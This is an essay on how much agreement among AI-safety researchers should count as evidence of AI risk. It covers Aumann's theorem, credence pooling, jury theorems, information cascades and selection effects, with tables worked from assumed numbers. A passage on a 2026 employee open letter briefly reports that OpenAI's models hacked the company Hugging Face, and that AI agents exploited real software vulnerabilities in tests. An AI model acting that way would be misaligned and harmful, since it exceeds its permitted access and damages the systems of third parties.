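This argument comes up in online debates about AI risk. In one forum discussion, a commenter appealed to Aumann to argue that machine learning researchers' doubts were evidence against the forum's pessimism. Another participant replied that this amounted to saying that anyone's belief is some evidence that it is true, and that such evidence is trivial to someone who has studied the details. A third argued that once a person has examined her opponents' arguments and found them weak, she learns nothing further from their disagreement.

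Aumann's theorem doesn't determine which person should move or in what direction, so it doesn't support the conclusion. Suppose a safety researcher and an outsider both put the risk at 20%. The researcher sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 6 and goes to 60%. The outsider sees an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 2 and goes to 33%. If they share their results, the combined ratio is 12 and both should go to 75%. The researcher should become more worried after learning what the less worried outsider knows, because the outsider's evidence also pointed towards danger.

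If the researcher had already seen the outsider's result, his estimate would give her no new information about AI, as the forum's third participant argued. But it might still be evidence that she had reasoned badly. Philosophers have developed this idea into a separate argument for taking disagreement seriously, which doesn't depend on Aumann's theorem.

Conciliationism is the view that someone who learns that an epistemic peer disagrees with her should become at least somewhat less confident in her belief. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as she is and about as good at judging the question. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend should become much less confident in her answer, because the two have been about equally reliable in the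 past and she has no reason, apart from the disputed calculation, to think that the other friend made the mistake.

This argument requires neither a common prior nor common knowledge, so it can apply to someone who hears a peer's opinion once and never replies. But Thomas Kelly objects that it gives too little weight to the original evidence, since a friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds for her answer than the other has for his. Critics also point out that most philosophers reject conciliationism, so its supporters should apparently become less confident in it.

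If a conciliationist splits the difference with each peer she meets, her final credence can depend on the order in which she meets them. If she begins at 80% and meets someone at 40% and then someone at 20%, she ends at 40%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 45%. She can avoid this by considering all the opinions together, but she has to decide how much each one adds to the others.

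It is hard to say who counts as a peer on AI risk. Machine learning researchers may understand the systems at least as well as safety researchers do, but many have spent less time on the arguments about misalignment. Outsiders who have studied those arguments closely, such as the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, have a stronger claim to count as peers. A safety researcher can't fairly exclude critics just because she thinks their conclusion is wrong. Machine learning researchers as a group don't dismiss the danger either, since their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster has been at least 5% in AI Impacts' recent surveys.

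People's motives also affect how much weight their opinions deserve. In George Orwell's *1984*, Winston Smith decides that he must be the mad one because his interrogator, O'Brien, seems to have considered and rejected every idea Smith has had. In an Econlib (2015) post, the economist Bryan Caplan responds that Aumann's reasoning applies only if O'Brien would also learn from Smith, and that O'Brien's use of torture counts against his credibility. In the debate about AI, employees of AI companies have financial reasons to play down the danger, and safety researchers' careers depend on others taking it seriously. Someone who discounts one group's opinions because of its motives should be prepared to discount the other's.

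### What persistent disagreement shows

One inference from disagreement is valid:

1. If all the assumptions of Aumann's theorem hold, two people have the same credence.
2. They have different credences.
3. Therefore, at least one of the assumptions fails.

When two people disagree, Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't identify which of its assumptions failed. They may have different priors, or they may lack common knowledge of each other's opinions. One of them may have updated badly or relied on something false. Lederman showed that they may disagree even when both have reasoned well, simply because they aren't sure of each other's reasoning.

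A long disagreement is weaker evidence of different priors than it looks. Theorists have shown that if two people agree about which states are possible, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to any finite number of levels, are compatible with a common prior. A defender of common priors can therefore always attribute the disagreement to a lack of common knowledge at some higher level. It is also unsafe to infer that people would agree if they knew each other's opinions. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports that disagreements can persist even when everyone knows about them.

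The theorem also doesn't show which side, if either, has reasoned badly. Suppose a safety researcher who puts the risk at 30% and a critic who puts it at 1% have argued for years. The researcher may have treated several reports of one experiment as separate experiments, or the critic may have dismissed her results without reading them. Or both may have responded correctly to everything they read but started from different priors. Someone who knows only their estimates can't tell these cases apart.

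## How much a consensus adds to the evidence its members share

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a training method is dangerous. Two researchers, who also started from even odds, tell her that their credence is now 80%. If each has run a separate test, each report represents a likelihood ratio of 4. Together they multiply her odds by 16, which raises her credence to 94%. If both researchers have read about the same test, the likelihood ratio of 4 counts only once, and her credence should rise to only 80%. If she had already read about that test and understood it, she would already be at 80%, and their reports should not change her credence.

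Rational convergence is the most flattering explanation of agreement for the safety field, because it implies that the field's members responded correctly to the evidence. But if the same arguments and results persuaded all of them, an outsider who already knows those arguments and results learns little more about AI from the number of people persuaded.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* explains the principle with a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night and, when on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night gives a slippery pavement a 9% chance. Once she knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90% and the time of day no longer matters. Similarly, an expert's opinion is a clue to what the evidence supports, and it loses its value to someone who can already see that for herself. Few outsiders are in that position with AI risk. Many have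 read some of the arguments and aren't sure they have understood them, so they can still learn from other people's opinions.

### When credences multiply

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simple rule for a person who learns someone else's credence but not the reasons for it. If her own credence is p and the other person's is q, her new credence should be

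pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This amounts to multiplying her odds by the other person's. Two people at 80% both move to 94%. Averaging their credences would leave them at 80%, as if the second person's evidence were worthless. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) cites a 2010 result by the philosopher Franz Dietrich that the rule effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin.

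The rule is a shortcut for full Bayesian updating, and Easwaran and colleagues describe several situations in which it gives the wrong answer. Two of them are common in any research community:

- **Shared background knowledge.** Three friends in Southern California each have a credence of 80% that Saturday will be sunny, simply because 80% of days there are. The rule would take them to 98%, though none of them has learned anything about Saturday. They should treat 80%, rather than 50%, as the credence that carries no news.
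- **Earlier conversations.** Two people at 60% talk to each other and both move to 69%. A third person, at 80%, then meets them. If she treats their new credences as independent, she goes to 95%. But each of the two is now reporting the same pooled evidence, so she should count it once and go to 90%.

A different problem arises when people share the same data but are unsure how to interpret them. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues adapt from David Christensen, two meteorologists study the same weather data. Each is certain that the data, read correctly, support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%. Both therefore have a credence of 55% in rain. When they learn that they agree, each becomes 90% confident that the data support 60%, and their credence in rain rises to 58%. A third meteorologist who independently reached the same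 view would raise it to just over 59%. Even a thousand could not raise it above 60%, because their agreement is evidence about how to read the data and adds no new data about tomorrow's weather.

### Ten million jurors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a jury is more likely than not to vote correctly, and the votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 101-member jury is right about 98% of the time.

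Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries and many expert panels don't meet Condorcet's independence condition. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". She will infer that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake. If the condition held, she could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

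In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Each juror is more likely than not to read that evidence as an ideal observer would, and jurors' mistakes are independent. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal reading. But the ideal reading can be false, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime.

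Suppose each juror has a 60% chance of reading the evidence correctly, and the evidence has a 90% chance of pointing to the truth:

| Jurors | Chance that the majority reads the evidence correctly | Chance that the majority's verdict is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 90% |

Adding jurors can't raise the last column above 90%. If a court starts from even odds and convicts only when guilt is more than 95% likely, it couldn't convict this defendant even if ten million jurors all voted guilty. In earlier models of dependent votes, jurors influenced one another or belonged to a few schools of thought. This dependence usually slowed the approach to certainty but didn't prevent it, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. Dietrich and List's limit comes from the evidence, so better jurors can't raise it either.

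The model also requires that jurors tend to read the evidence correctly. If the evidence is so confusing that each juror has only a 40% chance of getting it right, a larger jury is more likely to get it wrong. Much of the evidence about AI risk is so unusual that nobody can be sure whether experts have a better than 50% chance of reading it correctly.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Correlation gives another way to measure the value of a group's size. Suppose n people estimate some quantity and their errors are equally large on average, with a correlation of r between the errors of any two of them. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated and tend to cancel when someone averages the estimates. If r is 1, everyone makes the same error and averaging is useless. In between, the average is as accurate as the average of

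n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people with independent errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler with working out this equivalent number of independent experts in 1985.

| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | A thousand people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However large the group becomes, it never counts as more than 1/r independent people, where r is the correlation between its members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand people count as about two, and the last 990 together add less than a fifth of one independent opinion. An equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add one full opinion.

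If a group's effective number is low, its estimate is about as good as it was when the group was much smaller. The estimate can still be good, since two opinions from excellent judges may be enough.

The formula uses the correlation between members' errors. Nobody knows this correlation for estimates of AI risk, because researchers can measure errors only after they learn the right answer. Close agreement doesn't establish that the correlation is high, since people who are all accurate also agree. An outsider has to judge from indirect signs, such as how much of their reading the members share, or how their errors correlate on short-range forecasts about AI.

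### Leaders and followers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that some people's agreement adds no evidence. He considers a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree and is tempted to side with the larger camp. Suppose one camp consists of a guru and followers who believe whatever he believes. If the guru accepts a claim, his followers will accept it with probability 1 whether it is true or false. So once the novice knows the guru's opinion, the likelihood ratio for each follower is 1, and the followers add no evidence, however many there are. A follower's opinion adds evidence only if he is at least slightly more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

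In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad way to choose between experts, but he denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and says that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail when people choose carefully whom to follow. If a newcomer compares the records of ten forecasters and then copies every opinion of the best one, his choice gives a novice who hasn't seen the records evidence that this forecaster is reliable.

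Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that people can rely on the same source and still think for themselves, because each of them may watch for signs that the source has gone wrong. Suppose that if a leader were mistaken, each of ten followers would have a 10% chance of noticing and leaving. If they notice independently and all ten stay, the odds that the leader is right rise by a factor of 2.9. Ten independent opinions would usually raise the odds far more.

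In these cases, agreement seems to add evidence only if the people could have failed to agree. The philosopher Zach Barnett made this into a general test in 2019. Under his test, a shared belief is worth only as much as one person's belief, however many people hold it, if an observer could have predicted with certainty that they would all reach the same conclusion. The guru's followers fail this test, and so would twenty flawless reasoners with the same evidence and the same prior. An outsider would learn exactly what the evidence supports from the first of them, and nothing more from the other nineteen. Real researchers make mistakes, so their agreement is never quite this predictable.

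Boaz Miller asked in 2013 when knowledge, rather than luck or social pressure, is the best explanation of a consensus. He proposed three conditions: the members use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, several different lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the people who accept it come from varied social backgrounds. The AI safety field meets these conditions unevenly. Its members often mean different things by "doom", which counts against the first condition. They do cite several kinds of evidence, including theoretical arguments and experiments on current models, but people often interpret the experiments in light of the arguments. Hinton and Bengio, who came from mainstream AI research, add some variety of background, but many other members have similar educations and belong to the same social circle.

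### Information cascades

A group can also lose most of its members' evidence even when each of them reasons correctly. Two economics papers from 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described how this happens when people act in turn and see what others did but not why. The second paper called this an information cascade.

Suppose researchers announce one after another whether they think a safety technique works. Each has privately run a test that is right 70% of the time. They start from even odds, and anyone who finds the evidence balanced follows her own test result.

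The first two researchers say that the technique works. The third runs her own test and it fails, but she can infer that the first two tests succeeded. The evidence is two to one in favour, so she also says that it works. The fourth researcher knows that she would have said this whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and says that the technique works whatever his own test shows. Everyone after him does the same, and a thousand researchers end up agreeing on the basis of two tests.

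The consensus will be wrong about 16% of the time (0.3² divided by 0.7² + 0.3²). If the researchers had published their thousand test results, they would almost certainly have found the right answer. Each researcher can work out how little the earlier announcements reveal, so the researchers needn't be overconfident, but an outsider who counts their agreement as a thousand independent endorsements will be overconfident.

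This cascade depends on people announcing only a verdict. If they had announced their credences, the third researcher would have said 70% after her failed test and 93% after a successful one, so the others would have known her result. Cascades are also fragile. A single published result with a likelihood ratio of 20 against the technique would reverse everybody's opinion, because it would outweigh the two tests behind the consensus and a researcher's own successful test combined.

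The safety field's main beliefs probably don't come from a pure cascade, because its members publish their arguments at length and some publish numerical estimates. Cascades are more likely where people see one another's choices but not the reasons for them, such as when junior researchers decide which research programme to join.

### Checks on misreading

Even when people share all their evidence, having more of them interpret it can protect against mistakes. This helps most when the evidence settles the question for anyone who reads it correctly. Easwaran and colleagues revisit Christensen's example of a restaurant bill, where all the diners can see the total and the only doubt is whether somebody has miscalculated. If two friends separately work out the same share, each calculation counts as much as a new piece of evidence would, because one friend's mistake doesn't change the other's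 chance of making one.

It helps if many people check the logical steps of an argument for AI risk, but readers with the same training may all miss the same flaw. Suppose an outsider thinks an argument has a 50% chance of containing a flaw. If it does, there is a 95% chance that the flaw is an ordinary one, which each careful reader in the field has a 70% chance of spotting, and a 5% chance that it is of a kind nobody in the field would spot.

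| Readers in the field who have found no flaw | Outsider's credence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Nearly all of the increase in an outsider's credence comes from the first five readers. Suppose someone with a different background, who would have a 70% chance of spotting the other kind of flaw if it existed, then examines the argument and finds nothing. The outsider's credence rises to 98.5%, a larger increase than the previous 995 readers produced together. For the same reason, a critic who tries hard to refute an argument and fails gives an outsider better evidence than another sympathetic reader does.

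People can check an argument's reasoning without testing its premises. For example, a thousand people can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumption that advanced AI systems will pursue long-term goals without knowing anything about whether that assumption is true.

### The first and the thousandth signature

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the day the letter was released, and the software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

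The first signature shows that somebody inside a leading company was willing to say publicly that AI development might outrun human control. This is some evidence about AI, particularly if the signatory has seen results that the public hasn't. Early signatories also took a greater risk than later ones. While the petition was still circulating among staff, Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question* noted that it was unclear how many would sign, so somebody who signed then might have been one of very few.

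A reader who reaches the thousandth name already knows that many people in these companies are worried, so she would expect one more. If she treated each signature as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, a thousand of them would multiply her odds by about 21,000. It is more sensible to treat the whole list as one observation. She might think that a list this long was 60% likely if employees had seen alarming results inside their companies, and 20% likely if they had seen only what everyone else had. The list would then multiply her odds that there were such results by 3.

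The signatories shared many sources of information. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who followed the news already had that evidence. Employees of the same company also see many of the same internal results and hear the same leaders, and Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter.

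The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees that LinkedIn listed for each company, in figures quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

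If colleagues' errors had a correlation of 0.9 and errors at different companies were uncorrelated, the 1,095 signatures would count as slightly more than three independent opinions. The assumption of no correlation between companies is generous, because their staff read the same research.

The same caution applies to counting the 96% who didn't sign as opponents of the letter. Some of them never saw it, and others may have agreed with it but preferred to stay out of a public campaign. LinkedIn's figures also include many people whose jobs have little to do with AI research.

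A broader statement attracts more signatures, but each signature reveals less about what the signer believes. thezvi, who supports the letter, praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticizes the wording for the same reason. He suspects that readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while some signatories mean the end of humanity.

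Readers can learn more about AI from the 76 personal comments that accompanied an early version of the letter, because some give reasons. Dawn Song of Meta points to evidence that readers can examine for themselves, from tests in which AI agents found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google writes that the recent pace of progress shocked him even after three years in a job evaluating AI capabilities.

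The number of signatures is better evidence about people than about AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An employee who would support slowing down only if rival companies did the same needs to know how many people at those companies might agree, and whether those people know about one another. A thousand signatures are far more useful to her than one, even if every signatory had read the same evidence.

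## How to tell convergence from selection

An outsider who meets a thousand worried researchers can't tell from their agreement how many became worried by studying the evidence and how many joined the field because they were already worried. Selection can make a group much more worried and more united than the evidence warrants without anyone in it changing their mind.

### Who joins

Suppose everyone in a population sees the same evidence about AI, and a perfect reader of it would put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Real readers err in both directions. Their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are normally distributed around the log-odds of 10%, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them put the chance between 4% and 23%. Only people who put it above 25% are worried enough to join the safety field.

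About 14% of the population join. Their typical credence, found by averaging their log-odds and converting back, is about 36%, more than three times what the evidence warrants. The standard deviation of their log-odds is 0.43, less than half the population's, so they agree far more closely than the public does, even though they have never spoken to one another.

The members' credences also reveal little about how strong the evidence is:

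| Credence the evidence supports | Share of the population who join | Members' typical credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 30% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 45% |

If the evidence supported a risk of only 1%, about one person in 4,000 would join the group, but they would still put the risk at around 30%. The evidence strongly affects the group's size but hardly changes its average opinion. So an outsider would learn most from the share of people examining the evidence who end up worried. Nobody knows that share for AI risk, because people who look into the subject and lose interest rarely leave a record.

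Surveys have a similar problem, since worried people may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked for this in its 2023 survey of AI researchers by looking separately at respondents who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median therefore isn't explained by respondents who were especially interested in the subject, though people who didn't respond may differ in other ways. Safety researchers can't run this check on their own field, because everyone in it has thought about the subject.

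### Who stays for the next argument

Selection can continue after people begin to engage with the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which people hear the case for an unusual claim in rounds. How convincing a round seems to someone depends on its real strength plus random error. People who find it unconvincing drop out, while those who stay explain their remaining objections, which the next round addresses.

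Suppose there are five rounds, and each persuades 60% of the people who hear it:

| Round | People who hear it | Persuaded | Drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

Of the 130 people who heard the whole case, 78 believe it. They can truthfully say that most people who have engaged with all the arguments agree with them. But only about 8% of the original 1,000 found every round convincing.

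In another version, the case is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. If there are twenty steps and 90% of people accept each one, only 12% accept them all. Each sceptic has rejected a step that most people accept, so believers will find each sceptic's objection odd, even though sceptics are the large majority.

The 8% figure depends on the doubtful assumption that people who reject an early round would never have changed their minds later. Later rounds reply to objections, and those replies might have persuaded some of the 922 people who dropped out. If they would have persuaded a third of them, 39% of a random sample that heard everything would believe the claim. The strict order of the rounds matters less. In the discussion under the post, Charlie Steiner suggested that people might hear the arguments in any order and give up when they had had enough, and thought this would make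 little difference.

Even experts who have agreed to take a survey about AI risk sometimes give up partway. Of the 111 AI experts who took part in the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 87 reached the final third, which followed a section that gave most of them an argument about AI safety to read. The other 24 may have left for reasons unrelated to the argument.

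A user called 1a3orn pointed out that if a movement makes a weak argument early on, the people best able to criticize its later arguments leave before hearing them. The later arguments then face few objections and look stronger than they are. 1a3orn compared this to an advance-fee scam, in which an implausible opening drives away everyone except the people likely to pay, though nobody in the movement needs to intend the effect.

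Another commenter, Raemon, described being persuaded over about four years, partly by reading critics such as Robin Hanson and concluding that they hadn't understood or addressed the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as evidence for the arguments, but only limited evidence. In Trammell's model, most critics leave early, so they will respond badly to later arguments whether or not those arguments are sound. Critics who have studied the whole case and still reject it are more informative, as are people with no prior interest who agree to hear all of it.

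### Early joiners with better judgement

Under the assumptions of the 25% threshold example, an outsider should correct the members' 36% back down to 10%, because only their errors led them to join. In an online discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's draft report on power-seeking AI, one commenter made this point but then questioned it, because some people may be better at predicting AI catastrophes or quicker to notice warning signs. If the danger is real, these people will join first, and their beliefs will be more accurate than the public's. The commenter concluded that even the direction of the correction is unclear without further assumptions about the population.

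Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 are good at recognizing dangerous technologies. If AI is dangerous, 80 of them notice and join the field. If it isn't, only 5 join. Of the other 900 people, 90 join in either case, for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

| | Members | Good judges among them |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 170 | 47% |
| AI is not dangerous | 95 | 5% |

All the members of the group are worried about AI risk whether they converged on shared evidence or were selected for their worry, so an outsider can't tell which happened from their opinions. She could tell from the size of the group, but only if she knew how many people join for bad reasons.

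Later changes in opinion can help tell the two apart. If early joiners had mostly overestimated the danger by chance, more evidence should bring them back towards everyone else, whereas if they had noticed something real, other people should gradually come to agree with them. Other people have moved towards them on when very capable AI will arrive. In 2022 the date in AI Impacts' survey was still later than the one Ajeya Cotra had given in 2020, but by the end of 2024 it was earlier. This comparison is rough because the two questions differ. The researchers' median estimate of how dangerous such AI would be didn't change between 2016 and 2023. These results give some support to early joiners' judgement about timing but very little to their judgement about misalignment, which could be poor even if their judgement about timing is good.

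### Selection among arguments

Selection also affects which arguments people encounter. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who doubts high estimates of AI risk, has argued that people who take the danger seriously put much more effort into finding and spreading arguments for it than anyone does into arguments against it.

A skewed selection of arguments could badly mislead even a careful reader, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are ten independent arguments that AI is dangerous, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten equally strong arguments that it isn't. A reader who began at even odds and knew all twenty would remain at 50%. But if she has read nine of the arguments for danger and only three of those against, her odds rise by a factor of 64 and her credence reaches 98%. None of the twelve arguments was bad and she weighed each one correctly, but she mistakenly treated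 them as a fair sample.

One reply to Sempere was that every popular claim goes through some selection unrelated to its truth. People probably repeat eleven-syllable sentences slightly more often than twelve-syllable ones, for instance, but nobody thinks this makes a twelve-syllable sentence impossible to judge. When a question has had advocates on both sides for decades, a reader can usually find the arguments she is missing by searching a little more.

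This reply is good when someone has already published the missing arguments. LeCun, Hanson and Garfinkel have all written or spoken at length against parts of the case for AI risk, so the reader who knows nine arguments for danger and three against could easily find more against. If she spends a week looking for the best objections and her credence barely changes, selection among published arguments probably hasn't misled her much. The reply is less convincing about objections that nobody has worked out, because for much of the field's history hardly anyone had a reason to spend years developing them. AI companies now have a strong financial incentive to do so, which makes it less likely that a decisive objection remains undiscovered.

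### Splitting a change in the average

Selection changes who is in a group, while convergence changes what its members think. If someone asks the same people twice, and also asks those who joined and left in between, she can measure the two separately. The change in a group's average credence is the sum of three parts:

changes of mind = (1 − a) × (S₁ − S₀)

arrivals = a × (N − S₀)

departures = d × (S₀ − L)

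S₀ and S₁ are the average credences of the people who stayed, before and after. N is the average among newcomers, whose share of the new group is a. L is the average among people who left, whose share of the old group was d.

Suppose that in a community of 100 people, half put the risk at 10% and half at 30%, so the average is 20%. Over the next few years, 25 of the people at 10% lose interest and leave, and 25 newcomers arrive who put it at 55%. The average rises to about 31%, although none of the people who stayed changed their estimate.

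| Source of the change | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of mind | 75% × (23.3 − 23.3) | 0 |
| Arrivals | 25% × (55 − 23.3) | 7.9 |
| Departures | 25% × (23.3 − 10) | 3.3 |

Two ordinary surveys would show only that the community had become much more worried. If new evidence about AI came out between the surveys, many people would assume it had caused the change.

The calculation can count a change of mind as a change in membership. A newcomer may have been at 5% until she read a striking experimental result, which raised her estimate to 55% and led her to join. Someone who leaves may also have changed her mind first. An investigator would therefore have to ask newcomers what they believed before they became interested, and people often misremember this. If the people who stayed did change their minds, the calculation doesn't show whether evidence or one another's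 company persuaded them.

### What studies of the same people have found

No published study seems to have tracked how safety researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe changed as scaling results came out from 2020 to 2023. The available studies cover related groups or questions.

Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism, whose members have answered surveys for years. In *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time*, Hurford and Barnett (2017) compared the 2015 and 2017 survey answers of the same 184 people. About 20% (36 people) had raised AI to a top or near-top priority, while fewer than 4% (7 people) had lowered it from that level. The imbalance is far too large to be chance, and because the same people answered both surveys, it reflects members changing their minds about AI rather than newcomers joining.

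But the matched group contains nobody who had left, so it omits people who drifted away after deciding the worry was silly. The survey also measured priorities rather than probabilities. A person can raise AI to a top priority because she has come to care more about future generations or thinks the problem needs more money, without believing that catastrophe is more likely.

Comparing long-standing members with newcomers is a poor substitute for following individuals. In 2017, long-standing members were less likely than newcomers to prioritize global poverty, which suggests that people lose interest in it after joining. But Hurford and Barnett found the opposite pattern in the 2015 survey, so part of the 2017 difference may reflect who happened to join in which years.

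Another option is to ask people to recall how their priorities have changed. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and 54% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. This figure fits the matched data reasonably well, but it depends on memory and again leaves out people who had left the movement.

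AI has continued to rise in these surveys. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that it was level with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, and that about 70% of respondents considered it a top or near-top priority. They didn't report how the same individuals' views had changed between surveys. Strong engagement with the movement was the best predictor of people's priorities, and highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher. This could mean that involvement persuades people, or that people who already care about AI get more involved.

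The mix of respondents has also changed, with highly engaged people rising from 44% of the sample in 2019 to 55% in 2022. An earlier report on the *EA Survey* found that 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest priority only to a cause concerned with the long-term future, compared with 26% of less engaged ones. If those percentages had stayed constant, the growth in engagement alone would have raised the overall figure from about 35% to 38%. Support for work on AI grew among both groups, so the changing mix explains only part of the trend.

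Some AI researchers outside the movement have also been surveyed twice. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, this group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2062. In 2019, the group's date was 2076. The date for the full samples, which were made up mostly of different people, moved only from 2058 to 2060. The group's fourteen-year shift may be chance, since the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, but it illustrates how a stable average across two samples can hide changes in individuals' views.

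Nearly all the answers also came in before the first scaling-law paper, so they can't show how anyone responded to the scaling results. Zhang and colleagues asked how good or bad the effects of such machines would be, but they combined the matched group with the new respondents when they reported the answers. The later surveys that Grace and colleagues reported each drew a new sample, so they can't show how the same people's views changed. AI Impacts also expanded its survey in 2023 from two publication venues to six, but answers on extinction remained similar, which suggests that the expansion had little effect on them.

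The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a larger and more recent panel. It compares the answers that 264 AI experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved in nine months, and nobody joined either group during that time.

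This is what rational convergence on new evidence would look like, and selection could matter only through people who left the panel between the two surveys. But most individuals changed little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Also, the question is about AI's importance, so someone who thinks AI will transform the economy safely could give the same answer as someone who thinks it will kill everyone.

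For beliefs about catastrophe itself, the closest thing to panel data is a survey from a single event. At Harvard, 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event where Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their mean before the event was already 34 points above the average AI researcher's, a gap that self-selection partly explains.

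Audience members who had read a great deal about the subject arrived with much the same estimates as those who had read little. This counts against the idea that reading the arguments makes people worried, but it doesn't settle the question, because people who had read the arguments and weren't convinced probably didn't attend, and neither did people who had never worried.

The event did change some minds. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who described themselves as experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them. This is roughly what we would expect if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, although some may also have felt they were expected to sound worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and any who walked out unconvinced would be among them.

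### Learning that one was selected

A safety researcher who accepts that selection explains much of the agreement around her may wonder whether she should trust her own belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, examines such worries about where beliefs come from. In one example, he believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a partial cause of his belief and his reason for it. Other explanations of a belief, such as a person's upbringing, may identify a cause without giving any reason to think the belief is true.

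In one of White's examples, a party host questions people at the door and admits only those who believe a certain claim. A guest who discovers this learns why everyone at the party agrees, but nothing new about why she believes the claim, because she already believed it when she arrived. If the host had instead given each guest a pill that produces the belief, she would have good reason to doubt her belief.

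She should still give up any confidence she gained from the other guests' agreement. Suppose her own reading gave her a credence of 40%, and she went up to 60% because everyone she met agreed with her. When she finds out how the host chose the guests, she should go back to 40%. A safety researcher is in a similar position if she has become more confident because nearly all her colleagues share her worry, though some of them may also have given her arguments she hadn't heard before.

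In the example with the 25% threshold, a member at 36% has a further reason to reconsider, since 86% of the people who saw the same evidence were less worried than she was and stayed out of the field. How much this should move her depends on how carefully and how well they judged the evidence. If most of them only glanced at the headlines, she can learn little from their opinions. If they studied everything she did and are about as good as she is at judging such questions, her extra worry is probably a mistake. She would have the same reason to doubt it even if there were no safety field to join.

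## How to tell convergence from polarization inside a like-minded group

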